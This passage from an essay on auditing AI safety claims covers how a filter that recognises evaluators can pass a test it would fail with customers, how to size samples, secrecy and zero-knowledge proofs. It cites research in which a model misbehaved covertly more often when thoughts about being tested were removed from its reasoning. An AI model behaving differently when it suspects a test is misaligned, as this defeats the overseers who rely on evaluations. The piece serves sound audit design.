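Such recognition can ruin an otherwise sound test. Suppose the invented filter is itself a language model that can see account details. It blocks 99.7% of dangerous requests from a known evaluator but only 80% of the same requests from customers. The reviewer writes 1,000 excellent new requests, sends them from the evaluator's account and sees about three get through, so the verdict is "supported". The reviewer would have seen the same result if the filter had worked equally well for everyone. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1, and the test has become a check of form. Sending 10,000 requests from that account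 would give a more precise block rate for the evaluator, but not the rate for customers.

Nobody has shown that a real filter blocks more requests when it recognises the evaluator. Zhong and colleagues didn't test filters, and they found that well-known AI people got outright refusals about as often as anyone else. Behaviour also changed in both directions, so a recognised tester might see worse behaviour than customers do. But small changes matter when the claim is strict. If recognition raised the block rate by one percentage point, a filter that let through 2% of customers' dangerous requests would let through only 1% of the evaluator's.

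A model may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested, whoever the user is. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which researchers edited a model's written reasoning. The model misbehaved covertly more often when they removed thoughts about being tested, and less often when they inserted such thoughts.

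The best available remedy is to send some of the sampled requests from ordinary customer accounts that are paid for and used like any others. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 1% and 2%, the reviewer would need about 2,300 requests from each kind of account. The developer has to permit this in advance, because its staff may otherwise suspend the accounts, but it must not know which accounts or dates the reviewer will choose.

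Reviewers could also examine real conversations, where there is no tester to recognise. But if one conversation in 10,000 contains a dangerous biology request, finding 300 such requests means reading about 3 million conversations. An automated grader would have to read most of them, and the reviewer would never see the requests the grader missed.

### Secrecy, cost and the shortage of experts

New test requests are themselves dangerous, and they stop being new once they are in the developer's logs. The reviewer should use each set once, keep it secure and write another for the retest. Every round therefore takes a lot of work. If three biologists each spend three minutes judging each of 1,000 requests, the judging alone takes 150 hours.

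AI can save the experts some time. In Litvak's experiment, the best system reviewed a paper for about 30 cents. A developer's document could go through several such systems before a biologist sees it, so the biologist could focus on writing requests and judging doubtful answers. The systems would still miss omissions, and somebody would have to check their false alarms.

Zero-knowledge proofs might help with secrecy, because they show that a computation was done correctly without revealing the data behind it. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira et al., 2025) proposes using them in audits, for example to show that an approved model produced a particular output. The developer could keep its filter private and still prove that it had tested the same one customers use. Full proofs take a lot of computation, so the paper also discusses lighter methods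 that check a random sample of outputs or hide test inputs among ordinary ones. None of these methods can show that the test requests were realistic, so a biologist would still have to judge that.

### Which parts people have tried

Most parts of this review have been tried somewhere, though often a long way from AI safety documents:

| Part of the review | Where people have tried it | What remains untested |
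|---|---|---|
| Fixing the rules in advance | Liu and Yang's stroke models | A developer with a product launch at stake |
| Writing new test requests | Young's ten safety filters | Whether the mix matches real use |
| Random deep checks | Pollution audits in Gujarat | Claims that take weeks to test |
| Planted errors | Scientific papers, AI models, airport checkpoints | Safety cases and risk assessments |
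| Tests under different identities | Zhong and colleagues' experiments | Safety filters, over long periods of use |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Prototypes with fairly small models | Routine audits of the largest models |

There appears to be no published trial of the whole sequence on an AI developer's safety claim. Such gaps are common in the field. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 documents on auditing whole AI systems, 65.5% of which proposed a method instead of applying an existing one. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues went further than most by trying their process on two real systems, a document-tagging tool and one that helps allocate housing, and interviewing six experts about it. They call the results early evidence.

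Planting errors would be the easiest part to try next. A government testing institute could insert 20 errors into copies of a published risk assessment, mix in some unaltered copies, and give them all to the people and AI systems that normally review such documents. The test would not require the developer's permission or any dangerous material, and it would produce the first measured detection rate for reviewers of AI safety documents.
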